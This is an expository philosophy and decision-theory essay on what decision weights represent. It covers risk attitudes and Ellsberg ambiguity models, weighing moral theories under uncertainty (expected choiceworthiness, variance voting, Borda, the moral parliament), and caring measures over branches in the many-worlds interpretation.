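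*Rational risk‐aversion* (2024) raises another objection, based on a principle called Betweenness: if you are indifferent between two options, you should not mind if a coin decides which of them you get. With r(p) = p², an agent is indifferent between a sure 25 units and a 50% chance of 100. A fair coin toss between those options gives a 25% chance of 100, a 50% chance of 25 and a 25% chance of nothing. Its value is 0.75² × 25 + 0.25² × 75 = 18.75, so the agent would give up more than 6 units to avoid the toss. This seems harder to defend than Allais's choices, since the agent values the two options equally. But even if the objection succeeds, it applies to the agent's attitude to risk and not to its credences, which are the stated probabilities throughout.

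### Ellsberg's urn

In 1961, the economist Daniel Ellsberg described choices in which, unlike in Allais's problem, people do not know all the probabilities. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Most people would rather bet $100 on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow".

No single probability for black fits both choices, because the first implies that red is more likely than black and the second implies the reverse, since yellow wins either way. Adding a risk function does not resolve the conflict, because it never ranks a less likely win above a more likely one.

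One response is to represent the person's opinion as a set of probability functions instead of a single one. This is called imprecise credence. For the urn, the set contains every function that gives red a probability of 1/3, so the probability of black ranges from 0 to 2/3. Philosophers disagree about whether imprecise credences can be rational, but the evidence about the urn does not seem to favour any one number in that range.

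A set of probabilities gives each bet a range of expected utilities, so the person also needs a rule for choosing between ranges. The maxmin rule ranks bets by the lowest value in the range. Alpha-maxmin takes a weighted average of the lowest and highest values, where α is the weight on the highest. (Some writers put α on the lowest instead.)

The smooth ambiguity model, from Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2002), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making Under Ambiguity*, adds a second-order distribution μ, which says how likely the person thinks each probability function π is to be the right one. The value of a bet is

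V = Σ μ(π) × φ(expected utility of the bet under π)

where φ is an increasing function. If φ is a straight line, this is ordinary expected utility. If φ flattens as it rises, the person dislikes not knowing the chances. Suppose Ruth thinks it equally likely that the urn has no black balls or 60, and φ is the square root. Winning has a utility of 1. Red scores √(1/3) ≈ 0.58 and black scores ½ × √0 + ½ × √(2/3) ≈ 0.41. A known chance of about 0.17 would also score 0.41, so she treats black as no better than that, although on average she thinks its probability is 1/3.

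Here are the values of the four bets, with α set at 1/4 and the smooth values converted into known chances:

| Bet | Range of chances | Maxmin | Alpha-maxmin | Smooth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Black | 0 to 2/3 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 to 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

All three models fit Ellsberg's choices. In the first two, the set is naturally read as representing belief, and the minimum or α as representing attitude. In the smooth model, μ represents belief and φ represents attitude. Klibanoff and his co-authors imagine someone whose best guess of a chance is 20% but who acts more cautiously than if the chance were known to be 20%, because the guess rests on poorer information.

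One objection is that the sets in maxmin theory do not separate belief from attitude neatly, because economists infer the set from choices, and a larger set could mean either less information or more caution. For example, suppose one person thinks the urn could hold anywhere from 0 to 60 black balls and uses alpha-maxmin with α at 1/4, while another thinks it holds between 15 and 45 and uses strict maxmin. They make the same choices among all bets on the colour of the ball.

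A bet on the urn's contents would distinguish them. The first person would give up something for a bet that pays if there are fewer than ten black balls, which the second thinks is impossible. Klibanoff and colleagues recover μ from bets like this, where the payoff depends on which probability function is right. Outside the laboratory, such a bet might be on which of several experts is best informed. Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, give the smooth model a different foundation and study the case where the agent thinks that data could reveal the true probabilities. μ then passes at least one test for belief, since there is a fact that could show it to be wrong.

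### Caution or pessimism?

A maxmin chooser treats a bet on black as if the urn held no black balls. This could reflect caution about an unknown chance or a pessimistic belief about the urn. Offering the opposite bet is the simplest way to find out which. Someone who believes that black balls are rare should be eager to bet on "red or yellow". The maxmin chooser is not eager, and treats this second bet as if black had a probability of 2/3.

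The person might also make both choices because they suspect that the experimenter fills the urn to defeat whichever bet they pick. Sealing the urn before offering any bets should remove this suspicion but not the person's caution about ambiguity.

Economists use bets on opposite outcomes to separate people's attitudes to ambiguity from their beliefs. Suppose Ruth thinks a bet on rain is as good as a known 25% chance of the same prize, and a bet on no rain is as good as a known 55% chance. Her credences in rain and no rain must add up to 1, but these figures add up to 0.8, so the missing 0.2 reflects her attitude to ambiguity. *Belief hedges* (Baillon, Bleichrodt and colleagues, 2021) generalizes this idea, using sets of events chosen so that the unknown beliefs cancel out. *Measuring Ambiguity Attitudes for All (Natural) Events* (Baillon, Huang and colleagues, 2018) separates dislike of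 ambiguity from insensitivity, which is a tendency to treat different likelihoods as more alike than they are. If Ruth is averse to ambiguity but not insensitive, and her aversion lowers both figures by the same amount, her credence in rain is 0.35.

In *Measuring Beliefs under Ambiguity*, Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt and colleagues (2017) recovered beliefs from choices in an experiment on temperatures in Rotterdam and New York. Their method needs three measurements and accounts for aversion to risk and ambiguity. The estimated beliefs were well calibrated, as we would expect if people had sensible opinions about the weather and were merely reluctant to bet on them. But these estimates could be checked against a long temperature record, and a planner facing deep uncertainty has no such record.

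An agent's response to new information can also distinguish caution from pessimism. Suppose Ruth learns that the urn holds exactly 30 black and 30 yellow balls. In the smooth model, her value for the bet on black rises from 0.17 to 0.33, and her value for "red or yellow" rises from 0.62 to 0.67. Someone who believed that black had a 17% chance would also raise the first value, but would lower the second from 0.83 to 0.67, because any change in the probability of black that improves one bet makes the other worse.

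Tversky and Kahneman report evidence that people often prefer to bet on an event in their own area of competence rather than on a chance event they consider equally likely, even though the probability of the first event is vaguer. General pessimism about unknown chances would not produce this pattern.

We could also ask people what they believe. If Ruth says that black has a probability of 1/3 but bets as if it were 0.17, her answer is some evidence that the gap comes from caution. It is not conclusive, because caution may have affected her answer too. *From Subjective Probabilities to Decision Weights* (Weber, 1994) reviews evidence from several areas of psychology that people do not judge how likely an event is independently of how good or bad its outcomes would be.

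## Weights on moral theories

The uncertainty so far has been about facts, such as whether it will rain or how many balls in an urn are black. But a person can know all the relevant facts and still be unsure what to do. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) gives the example of Alice, who has £20. She knows that it would buy either a pleasant meal out or four bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. But she does not know how strong her obligations to distant strangers are, so she is unsure whether she is free to spend the money on dinner. This is normative uncertainty, which is uncertainty about which moral or other evaluative theory is correct.

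The best-known rule for such cases copies expected utility theory, with moral theories in place of states of the world. Choiceworthiness is how good an option is according to a given moral theory. The expected choiceworthiness of an option A is

EC(A) = Σ C(Tᵢ) × CWᵢ(A)

where C(Tᵢ) is the agent's credence in theory Tᵢ, and CWᵢ(A) is the choiceworthiness of A on that theory. The rule is to choose the option with the highest total.

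MacAskill and colleagues defend this rule for theories that share a common scale. One of their arguments concerns a diner who is sure that it is wrong to eat a person but unsure whether chickens are persons. She may not know whether her doubt is factual, about what chickens can experience, or moral, about what makes a being a person. It would be strange if she had to settle which kind of doubt she has before deciding what to eat. They would apply the correct rule for factual uncertainty, whatever it is, to moral theories too, so if Buchak is right about risk, the weight on a moral theory may also include an attitude to risk.

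### Fish or tofu

Suppose Devon is choosing between a fish curry and a tofu curry. The tofu curry would give him 5 units of pleasure. The fish curry would give him 10 but cause 1,000 units of suffering to fish. Devon has 25% credence in T1, a theory on which a unit of fish suffering matters a tenth as much as a unit of human suffering, and 75% credence in T2, on which fish suffering does not matter at all. Human pleasure counts equally on both theories.

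| | T1 | T2 | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devon's credence | 25% | 75% | |
| Fish curry | −90 | 10 | −15 |
| Tofu curry | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Devon should buy the tofu curry, although he is 75% confident that the fish curry is the better choice. If T2 is true, choosing tofu loses only 5 units of choiceworthiness, but if T1 is true, choosing fish loses 95. The fish curry has the higher expected choiceworthiness only if his credence in T1 is below 5%.

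### Credence times scale

If we divide all of T1's numbers by ten, the fish curry scores −9 on T1 and the tofu curry scores 0.5. Someone certain of T1 would make the same choices as before, because only the size of the unit has changed. But Devon would switch to the fish curry, because its expected choiceworthiness is now 0.25 × (−9) + 0.75 × 10 = 5.25, while the tofu curry's is 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 5 ≈ 3.9.

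He would also switch if we left the scale alone and divided his odds on T1 by ten, from 1 to 3 down to 1 to 30. That is a credence of about 3%, which is below the 5% threshold. In general, multiplying a theory's numbers by k has the same effect on every choice as multiplying the odds on that theory by k. (Adding a constant to a theory's numbers has no effect, because it raises every option equally.) The effective weight on a theory is therefore its credence times its scale, adjusted so that the weights add up to 1:

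weight on Tᵢ = [C(Tᵢ) × kᵢ] / Σ [C(Tⱼ) × kⱼ]

This is the same rescaling that hid Mr Smith's beliefs about his wife's operation, with theories in place of states.

An observer could not separate the two factors by watching Devon order more meals, because k multiplies T1's numbers at every meal. Watching him respond to arguments would not help either, because k multiplies his odds by a fixed factor, as Ruth's extra concern about rain multiplied hers.

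MacAskill and colleagues argue that two theories can differ in scale alone. In their example, Sophie believes that everyone's welfare matters, but that the welfare of her family and friends matters more because of her relationship with them. She then comes to think that everyone's welfare matters equally. This may be because relationships never added any value, so her family and friends matter less than she had thought, or because she has a morally important relationship with every human being, so strangers matter more than she had thought. The two views rank all options the same, but more is at stake on the second.

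Suppose Sophie originally counted her family's welfare twice as much as a stranger's. The numbers in the kinship view are then all double those in the view without kinship. If she has 20% credence in the kinship view and 80% in a rival moral theory, she will act as though she had 33% credence in the view without kinship.

Sophie can tell the two views apart without making any choices, because they involve different reasons why people's welfare matters. It would also make sense for her to feel disappointed about her family on one view and newly connected to strangers on the other. Someone who thinks a moral theory is only a ranking of options will not be persuaded, and will say Sophie has found two ways of describing one theory.

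### Looking for a common scale

Unlike Devon's theories, many moral theories have no unit in common. In *Does MITE Make Right?*, Hedden considers someone who is certain that only happiness matters but unsure whether to rank worlds by total or average happiness. She can raise the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion, but doing so would halve average happiness from x to x/2. Total happiness would rise by 6 billion times x, while the average would fall by x/2. If we use these numbers without rescaling them, she should increase the population unless she thinks the average view is more than 12 billion times as likely as the total view. We could multiply the average view's numbers by some large constant, but nothing in either theory determines which constant to use.

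In *Decision-Making under Moral Uncertainty*, Sepielli discusses his earlier proposal to match theories on rankings they share. For example, the total and average views rank one-person worlds the same way. On both, a happiness level of 10 is better than 4, which is better than 2, and the gap from 10 to 4 is three times the gap from 4 to 2. We could therefore give these worlds the same numbers on both views.

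But Hedden shows that the views also agree about the proportions between worlds that contain two people at those levels. If we match the one-person worlds, the two-person worlds score 10, 4 and 2 on the average view but 20, 8 and 4 on the total view. Matching the two-person worlds instead would halve the total view's scale, and we have no reason to prefer either match. Sepielli now accepts that the proposal fails.

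The philosopher Jacob Ross suggested using choices to define the scale. Suppose we say that the moral difference between ordering veal and a vegetable wrap is a hundred times greater on Peter Singer's theory than on traditional morality. For Ross, this partly means that someone torn between the two theories should order the wrap once their credence in Singer's theory passes about 1%. Hedden objects that this is circular if the purpose of the scale is to work out what such a person should choose. The method could still help make our judgements about different cases consistent, but Hedden has few firm judgements of this kind to start from. An observer can't use the method to discover someone's beliefs, because they would already need to know the person's credence to get the scale.

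### Variance voting

Other philosophers choose a scale by a rule of fairness. Ted Lockhart proposed that we treat the best option as equally good on every theory and the worst option as equally bad. MacAskill and colleagues object that this gives too much influence to theories that sort all actions into two grades. They imagine someone with a 1% credence in a theory that forbids all lying and a 99% credence in a form of utilitarianism on which the worst possible act is to force ten billion people to live in agony. If we equalise the best and worst across all possible acts, lying is as bad on the first theory as forcing ten billion people to live in agony is on the second. This person would have to tell the truth to a murderer at the door, even if a lie would save her family.

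Their own proposal, variance voting, divides each theory's numbers by their standard deviation, which measures how far the options typically lie from the theory's average. This is meant to give theories "equal say", so that a theory's influence depends only on the agent's credence in it. One of their arguments is geometrical and represents a theory's numbers as a point in a space with one dimension for each option. A theory on which all options are equally good has no influence on any choice, and the distance from any other theory to the nearest such point is proportional to that theory's standard deviation. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore puts all these other theories at the same distance from the nearest point with no influence.

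Their other argument uses the idea of voting power. Suppose we do not yet know how an agent's credence will be spread across theories, and we add a little credence to one of them. Under variance voting, the expected improvement in the agent's choice, by that theory's standards, is the same whichever theory we pick. No other way of setting the theories' scales has this property.

We can apply variance voting to Devon if we pretend that T1 and T2 have no unit in common. (Since they do share one, MacAskill and colleagues would simply use it.) On T1, the curries have an average score of −42.5 and each lies 47.5 away from it. On T2, the average is 7.5 and each lies 2.5 away. Subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation gives:

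| | T1 | T2 | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devon's credence | 25% | 75% | |
| Fish curry | −1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Tofu curry | 1 | −1 | −0.5 |

Devon now buys the fish curry. With only two options and two theories that disagree about them, equalising the spreads removes all information about stakes, so the more probable theory determines the choice.

The result also depends on what else is on the menu. Suppose the shop has a stale vegetable sandwich that would make Devon ill, with a choiceworthiness of −30 on both theories. If we count the three options equally, the standard deviation is about 39 on T1 and 18 on T2, and the scores become:

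| | T1 | T2 | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish curry | −1.32 | 0.84 | 0.30 |
| Tofu curry | 1.10 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Stale sandwich | 0.21 | −1.40 | −1.00 |

Devon switches back to the tofu curry because of a sandwich he would never buy. In the units of the original table, the effective weight on T1 rises from 1.7% to 13%, while his credence stays at 25%. The sandwich is not evidence about whether fish matter, so the change in weight cannot be a change in belief.

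MacAskill and colleagues acknowledge that measuring the spread over the available options can have this kind of effect. They still tentatively prefer it to measuring the spread over all conceivable options, because nobody could do that in practice. Sepielli objects to any scale imposed on theories from outside. He argues that theories, unlike people, cannot be treated unfairly, and that what we have reason to do should not depend on which scaling method we happened to pick. MacAskill and colleagues agree that variance voting does not reveal how theories really compare. They recommend it for cases where there is no fact about how the theories compare and the agent still has to choose.

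Some moral theories have no numerical scale to adjust. Hedden describes one on which you may either keep $1,000 or give it to charity, but if you give it, you should send it online rather than by post, which is slower. Keeping the money is neither better nor worse than either way of giving it, although sending it online is better than posting it. No set of numbers fits this pattern, because keeping the money would have to score the same as two options with different scores.

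### Favourites, ballots and seats

Some philosophers avoid the problem of scales by not comparing stakes. Under My Favourite Theory, which Edward Gracely proposed in the 1990s, an agent acts on the theory it thinks most likely to be true. Devon would buy the fish curry, even if T1's numbers were a million times larger. His credences only determine which theory he acts on, so T2 gets a decision weight of 1 whether his credence in it is 51% or 99%.

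The choice then depends on how finely we divide theories. Suppose Devon notices that T2 comes in four versions that differ only on a question about human pleasure, and he has a credence of 18.75% in each. T1 is now his favourite theory at 25%, so he should buy the tofu curry, although he is still 75% confident that fish do not matter.

Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman reply that we should count two versions as one theory if the agent is certain she will never face a choice on which they differ. But people can rarely be certain of that. MacAskill and colleagues describe someone with a 2% credence in utilitarianism and a 1% credence in each of 98 versions of a rival theory that gives priority to the badly off. The versions differ only in rare cases, but she would have to act as a utilitarian even when all 98 disagreed with utilitarianism.

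My Favourite Theory also rules out compromise. In another of their cases, Susan is evenly split over whether the welfare of chimpanzees matters. One of her options is fine if their welfare doesn't matter and extremely wrong if it does. A second is the reverse, and a third is slightly wrong either way. The third seems the most sensible, but Susan would never choose it by following one theory, because each theory ranks another option above it.

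Voting methods allow compromise by treating credences as shares of the vote. For theories that only rank options, MacAskill and his co-authors recommend the Borda rule, under which an option gets one point for each option it beats on a theory, multiplied by the agent's credence in that theory. Suppose a judge can convict an innocent man to appease a violent crowd, order a retrial or acquit him. Her credences and rankings are:

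| Theory | Credence | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 35% | Convict, retrial, acquit |
| Common sense | 34% | Retrial, acquit, convict |
| Duty-based theory | 31% | Acquit, retrial, convict |

If each percentage point counts as one ballot, conviction scores 35 × 2 = 70, acquittal scores 34 + 31 × 2 = 96, and a retrial scores 35 + 34 × 2 + 31 = 134. She should order the retrial, whereas under My Favourite Theory she would convict.

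In the moral parliament, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom described in 2009, each theory has delegates in proportion to the agent's credence in it, and the delegates bargain before they vote. Devon's parliament might have 25 delegates for T1 and 75 for T2. The T1 delegates care a great deal about dinner, and the T2 delegates would give up little by letting Devon eat tofu. The two groups could therefore agree that Devon will eat tofu and that the T1 delegates will support the T2 delegates on another question, such as whether Devon gives money to a hospital or a fish sanctuary.

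A majority that could win every vote would have no reason to make such deals. Bostrom therefore suggested that the delegates bargain as if each option's chance of winning equaled its share of the votes, although the option with the most votes actually wins.

Nobody has to convert T1's units into T2's, because each delegate compares issues by only one theory's standards. But the effect of Devon's 25% credence on his dinner now depends on what else is on the agenda. An observer who saw him choose tofu could not tell whether T1's delegates had most of the seats or had traded away their influence over the hospital.

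### Is the credence a belief?

Even after we have dealt with the scale, it is not obvious that Devon's 25% is a degree of belief. T1 is not true on 25% of occasions, and most philosophers think a fundamental moral theory is necessarily true if it is true at all. MacAskill and colleagues point out that the same is true of mathematical claims. Yet if you have not worked out the 1,000th digit of π, you can reasonably have a credence of 10% that it is a 7 and pay up to 10 cents for a bet that pays $1 if it is.

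Moral credences also respond to arguments, as beliefs should. Sepielli gives the example of whether you ought to push a man off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley. One reason to think it wrong is the doctrine of double effect, which forbids harming someone as a means to a good end. If you come to reject the doctrine, you should become more confident that pushing him is right, but not certain, since it may be wrong for some other reason. However, nobody knows how to settle a bet on T1, whereas a computer can settle a bet on the digit of π.

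Non-cognitivists doubt that there is anything to settle, because they hold that a moral judgement is a desire, or something like one, and not a belief. In 2002, the philosopher Michael Smith argued that this view cannot explain how moral judgements vary. A person's judgement that something is wrong has a certitude (how confident they are), an importance (how wrong they think it is) and a robustness (how well the judgement would survive new information and reflection). A desire varies only in strength and stability, so it cannot account for all three.

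Certitude, importance and stability vary separately. You might be fairly unsure that an independent life has great value, but quite sure that bodily pleasure has moderate value. So if the strength of a desire represents importance, it cannot also represent certitude. Stability cannot represent certitude either, because someone who adopts a new set of strong moral opinions every time they read a newspaper can be very sure of each opinion while it lasts.

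On a simple non-cognitivist view, then, Devon is reluctant to buy fish, and his reluctance has a certain strength. That strength plays the role of credence times scale, but his mind contains no separate credence and scale. This goes beyond the problem that his choices don't reveal his credence, because he would have no separate credence to reveal.

Leading non-cognitivists accept that people can be morally uncertain, and they have looked for more structure in moral judgements to explain how. James Lenman suggests that a moral judgement combines a desire with an ordinary belief. The desire is to do whatever an improved version of oneself would want, such as a fully informed and clever one, and the belief is about what that would be. Certitude is the strength of the belief. But someone might be sure what a fully informed and clever version of themselves would want and still wonder whether it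 was right.

Michael Ridge tries to capture this doubt by making certitude depend partly on how strong the person's desire to follow the adviser is compared with their other desires. The philosophers Krister Bykvist and Jonas Olson object that a person who fell in love, or started to want ice cream more, would then become less certain about morality, because their other desires would have grown. If certitude depended on the desire's absolute strength instead, an episode of depression could remove someone's moral certainty.

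Sepielli's own answer for non-cognitivists uses an attitude Mark Schroeder calls "being for". To think that murder is wrong is to be for blaming people for murder. Certitude is how strongly you are for blaming, and importance is how severe the blame would be. Someone who is sure that tax evasion is a minor wrong is strongly for blaming people mildly for it. Devon is weakly for blaming people severely for eating fish. This gives non-cognitivists two separate quantities that can stand for credence and scale.

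MacAskill and colleagues, drawing on papers by Bykvist and Olson, argue that "being for" does not behave like credence. If a demon threatened to torture your family unless you were for blaming people who break promises, you might come to be strongly for blaming them without becoming any more confident that breaking promises is wrong. Depression could also make you less strongly for blaming anyone, even if your moral opinions stayed the same.

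Credences also have a maximum of 1, and it is hard to say what the maximum for an attitude like this would be. Sepielli proposes that everyone is fully for "blaming or not blaming", just as everyone is certain that an action is either wrong or not wrong. A person who is less than certain that breaking promises is wrong would then have to be more strongly for "blaming or not blaming" than for blaming. Bykvist and Olson find it hard to see what this preference could lead anyone to do.

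People also compare moral certainty with other kinds. You can be more certain that 2 + 2 = 4 than that you should maximise happiness, but it is unclear how a belief could be stronger than an attitude of a different kind. Schroeder could reply by treating all beliefs as cases of "being for", so that to believe something is to be for proceeding as if it were true. This would put both kinds of certainty on one scale, but Schroeder admits that it has many drawbacks. One is that Ruth's policy of planning for bad weather, which looked like the opposite of a belief, would be hard to distinguish from a belief that it will rain.

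These objections do not prove that non-cognitivism cannot account for moral credence, and MacAskill and his co-authors do not claim they do. But people who think moral judgements are beliefs can explain Devon's 25% much more simply, by saying that he partly believes T1.

### Should moral credences guide choice?

Even if Devon's 25% is a belief, he may have no reason to multiply anything by it. Hedden tentatively argues that what people ought to do depends on their uncertainty about facts but not on their uncertainty about fundamental moral truths. The philosopher Brian Weatherson also rejects hedging between moral theories. If they are right, Devon should take account of his doubts about how much fish suffer but value the possible outcomes by whichever moral theory is true. If T1 is true, it should have a decision weight of 1, although his credence in it is only 25%.

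Hedden starts from the reasons for taking factual uncertainty into account. Suppose you give a friend pills for a headache, with good reason to think they are painkillers, and they turn out to be rat poison. It seems wrong to blame you, because you were in no position to know. But if people can discover fundamental moral truths by reflection alone, they are always in a position to know them, at least in principle. The example of a digit of π is a good reply to this argument, because you can reasonably be unsure of the digit even though calculation alone would settle it.

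Philosophers also disagree about whether moral ignorance is an excuse. Elizabeth Harman gives the example of protesters who yell at women outside abortion clinics. Some of them may have come to their views responsibly, but Harman thinks that, assuming abortion is permissible, we should still blame them. Sepielli agrees that a Nazi's great confidence in Nazism would be no excuse. He concludes that moral uncertainty should still guide choice, but that the relevant numbers are what some philosophers call epistemic probabilities, which do not depend on how confident anyone actually is. If Devon says that there is a 25% chance that fish matter, he expresses his own credence, but his claim is about fish and could be mistaken. On this view, the right weight for T1 might differ from Devon's credence even after we have settled the scale.

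Weatherson and Hedden also think that moral hedging shows the wrong kind of motivation. Good people care about honesty, their children and the suffering of others. Someone who hedges between moral theories seems to care about avoiding wrongdoing, whatever that turns out to be, and critics call this a fetish. MacAskill and colleagues reply that a good person cares about avoiding wrongdoing as well as about these particular things. Someone who did not care at all whether her actions were wrong would have no reason to change what she cared about when she discovered she had been acting wrongly. Devon can avoid the fish curry because the suffering of fish may matter, without thinking about wrongness in the abstract. Weatherson accepts that a person may reasonably avoid an action because it might be cowardly, which permits some hedging between moral views.

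Podgorski, in *Normative Uncertainty and the Dependence Problem*, defends hedging with cases in which a person's beliefs about the facts depend on their beliefs about morality. An honest angel with a perfect understanding of good and bad brings Heloise a box and tells her that something very good will happen if she opens it. From the noise inside, she can tell that it contains one of two rare creatures, an azzip or a buzzip. She is evenly split between two theories about the value of releasing them:

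| | Theory A | Theory B |
|---|---|---|
| Release an azzip | 1 | −2 |
| Release a buzzip | −2 | 1 |

Heloise should obviously open the box. She does not know which creature is inside, but she knows that releasing it would be good. But suppose that Theory A is true and that she follows Hedden's approach. She has a credence of 50% that each creature is the one inside, so opening the box has an expected value of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−2) = −0.5, and she should leave it shut.

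Maximising expected choiceworthiness goes wrong in the same way if Heloise uses a 50% chance of each creature under both theories. She can fix this by asking what the box would contain if each theory were true. The angel has brought an azzip if Theory A is true and a buzzip if Theory B is true, so opening the box scores 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1. If a devil had brought the box and truthfully promised something very bad, opening it would score −2 by the same method, and she should leave it shut.

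Podgorski argues that people who ignore moral uncertainty have no similarly easy way to repair their view. If they told Heloise to assume that Theory A is true when she estimates what is in the box, she would act as if she were certain that it held an azzip, though her credence is only 50%. Their view was supposed to respect her uncertainty about the facts. The example is a strong reason to let moral credences affect choice in at least some cases. It does not help with finding a common scale, because Podgorski stipulates that the two theories measure value in the same units.

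## Caring about the branches of a many-worlds universe

In each case so far, at most one of the possibilities the agent weighed is real. Ruth's afternoon will be either wet or dry, and at most one of Devon's moral theories is true. But some physicists and philosophers believe that every possible result of a quantum measurement happens. Someone who believes this still has to decide how much each result should count, and it is hard to see how those weights could express a belief about which result will occur.

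### Every result happens

Quantum mechanics describes a physical system by its quantum state, which gives each possible result of a measurement a number called an amplitude. Under the Born rule, the probability of a result is the square of the size of its amplitude. For example, if an electron's spin has an amplitude of √(1/3) for "up" and √(2/3) for "down", an experimenter should expect to see "down" two times out of three. Adlam and Barandes note in *Against Many Worlds* (2026) that physicists have confirmed the rule's predictions many times, in some cases to 13 decimal places.

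The Schrödinger equation, which governs how quantum states change, never yields a single result. If we apply it to the experimenter as well as the electron, they end up in a combined state with two parts. In one part the spin is up and she sees "up", and in the other it is down and she sees "down". In 1957, the physicist Hugh Everett proposed taking this description literally. Wallace (2026) explains in *The Case for the Everett Multiverse* that decoherence stops the two parts from interfering with each other, and each then looks to its inhabitants like an ordinary world. These parts are called branches. A branch's weight is its squared amplitude, so the "up" branch has a weight of 1/3 and the "down" branch 2/3.

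Branching can happen outside a laboratory. A cosmic ray both hits and misses a strand of DNA, and soon the cell has mutated in one branch but not in another. Wallace thinks our best physics, taken as it stands, commits us to this picture. Adlam and Barandes think the picture cannot account for the Born rule and is therefore not a viable reading of quantum mechanics.

Their complaint explains why probability is such a problem here. Suppose a jar holds 100 marbles, of which 43 are red. The fraction of red marbles, 43%, becomes a probability only when somebody picks a marble by a method that doesn't depend on colour. In a many-worlds universe, nobody picks a branch, because all the branches exist. An experimenter who knows the electron's state can be certain that there will be a branch with each result, so it is unclear what the numbers 1/3 and 2/3 are probabilities of.

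### What should Alice expect to see?

In *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse*, Greaves (2003) imagines a physicist, Alice, who accepts the many-worlds view and is about to measure a particle's spin. She knows that there will soon be one Alice who has seen "up" and another who has seen "down".

The philosopher Simon Saunders argued that Alice should still feel uncertain. He thought she could expect one of three things: to experience nothing, to become both later Alices, or to become exactly one of them. Expecting nothing is implausible, since branching does not kill her. Expecting to become both makes no sense, because the later Alices do not share a mind, and we have no idea what it would be like to anticipate seeing two incompatible results at once. So she should expect to become one of them, without knowing which. If Saunders is right, ordinary decision theory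 applies to Alice without changes.

Greaves and Saunders agree that being the same person over time consists only in physical and psychological connections between earlier and later stages of a life. Alice has no soul that must travel down one branch or the other. Greaves argues that this leaves Alice with nothing to be uncertain about. All it takes for Alice to see "up" is that some later person sees "up" and is connected to her in the right way. One such person will see "up" and another will see "down". Alice therefore knows that she will see "up" and that she will see "down", although no later Alice will see both.

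Saunders might reply that Alice can be sure only of what all her successors will see, and that there is no fact about which result she will get. Greaves answers that if there is no fact, there is nothing to be unsure about. An electron often has no exact location. Someone who knows this is not uncertain about where the electron is, because asking for its exact location falsely assumes that it has one. Asking "Which result will Alice's successor see?" also falsely assumes that she has only one successor.

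We could say that Alice counts as uncertain as long as she gives some importance to both results when she makes decisions. But the original worry was that a theory designed for uncertain agents might not apply to her, and redefining uncertainty in this way would simply assume that it does. (Greaves accepts that each later Alice will be uncertain which branch she is in until she looks at the dial, but that comes after the split.)

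Price (2008), in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, adds an objection that does not depend on any theory of personal identity. People can make sensible choices on their deathbeds about a future they will not see, so decision theory does not require the chooser to survive. Suppose someone is dividing benefits among a group of children and learns that he will be reincarnated as one of them. He might start to care only about that child, but it would be absurd to say that rationality requires him to. Similarly, if Alice cares about what happens in every branch, she need not ask which later Alice she will "become".

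### Olives and chocolate

Greaves concludes that we should give up the uncertainty and keep the decision theory. She starts from Derek Parfit's work on imaginary cases in which one person divides into two. Parfit argued that what matters in survival is that there will be future people connected to you in the right way. If there will be two such people, you have the same reason to care about each as you ordinarily have to care about your single future self.

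This tells Alice to care about all her successors, but not how to weigh their interests against each other. Suppose she can sign a form before a spin measurement. If she signs, her "up" successor will be force-fed olives, which she hates, and her "down" successor will get chocolate. If she does not sign, nobody gets any food. Say the outcomes are equally spaced in utility:

| | "Up" successor | "Down" successor |
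|---|---|---|
| Sign | −1 (olives) | 1 (chocolate) |
| Don't sign | 0 (hungry) | 0 (hungry) |

Alice knows exactly what will happen whether or not she signs, but she still can't decide without weights. If she gives her "down" successor a weight of c and her "up" successor a weight of 1 − c, signing is worth c − (1 − c) = 2c − 1, so she should sign if c is more than 1/2.

Greaves calls these weights a caring measure, meaning a set of weights that add up to 1 and represent how much an agent cares about each of several things it takes to be real. Alice can use them in place of probabilities in the expected utility formula without changing the arithmetic, but their interpretation is different. Ruth's decision weight on rain could mix belief with concern, whereas Alice has a credence of 1 that each result will happen, so any difference between her weights has to come from how much she cares about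 each result.

According to Greaves, a rational believer in many worlds cares about her successors in proportion to their branch weights. If the "down" branch has a weight of 2/3, signing is worth 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3, and Alice should sign because she cares more about the successor who gets the chocolate. Greater similarity to Alice can't explain this preference, since both successors remember her past equally well. If Greaves is right, the weight of a branch matters in itself.

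One might object that choosing is pointless if everything happens anyway. Greaves replies that signing the form leads to one collection of branches and not signing to another, and only the collection Alice chooses will exist. Price is less sure, because any intention has some small chance of failing. If Alice decided to sign, she would then still have a few low-weight successors who did not sign.

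### From symmetry to squared amplitudes

Savage's theorem allows Ruth to have any credence in rain. In 1999, the physicist David Deutsch claimed a much stronger result for quantum measurements, which was that an agent who satisfies some plausible axioms has to use the squared amplitudes as her weights. Wallace, in *Everettian Rationality*, argued that Deutsch's proof essentially succeeds if we assume that the many-worlds view is true. In *A formal proof of the Born rule from decision-theoretic assumptions* (2009), he gave a more rigorous version. These are its main axioms about preference:

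| Axiom | What it requires of Alice |
|---|---|
| Ordering | She ranks the available acts consistently. |
| Diachronic consistency | If all her successors would prefer one way of continuing to another, she prefers it too. |
| Branching indifference | She does not mind a further split that leaves every successor's reward unchanged. |
| State supervenience | Her preferences between acts depend only on the physical states they produce. |
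| Continuity | Very small changes to two acts do not reverse her preference between them. |

Wallace also assumes that Alice has enough options. For example, she can set up branches with any weights she likes, and she can erase the record of a result while keeping the reward.

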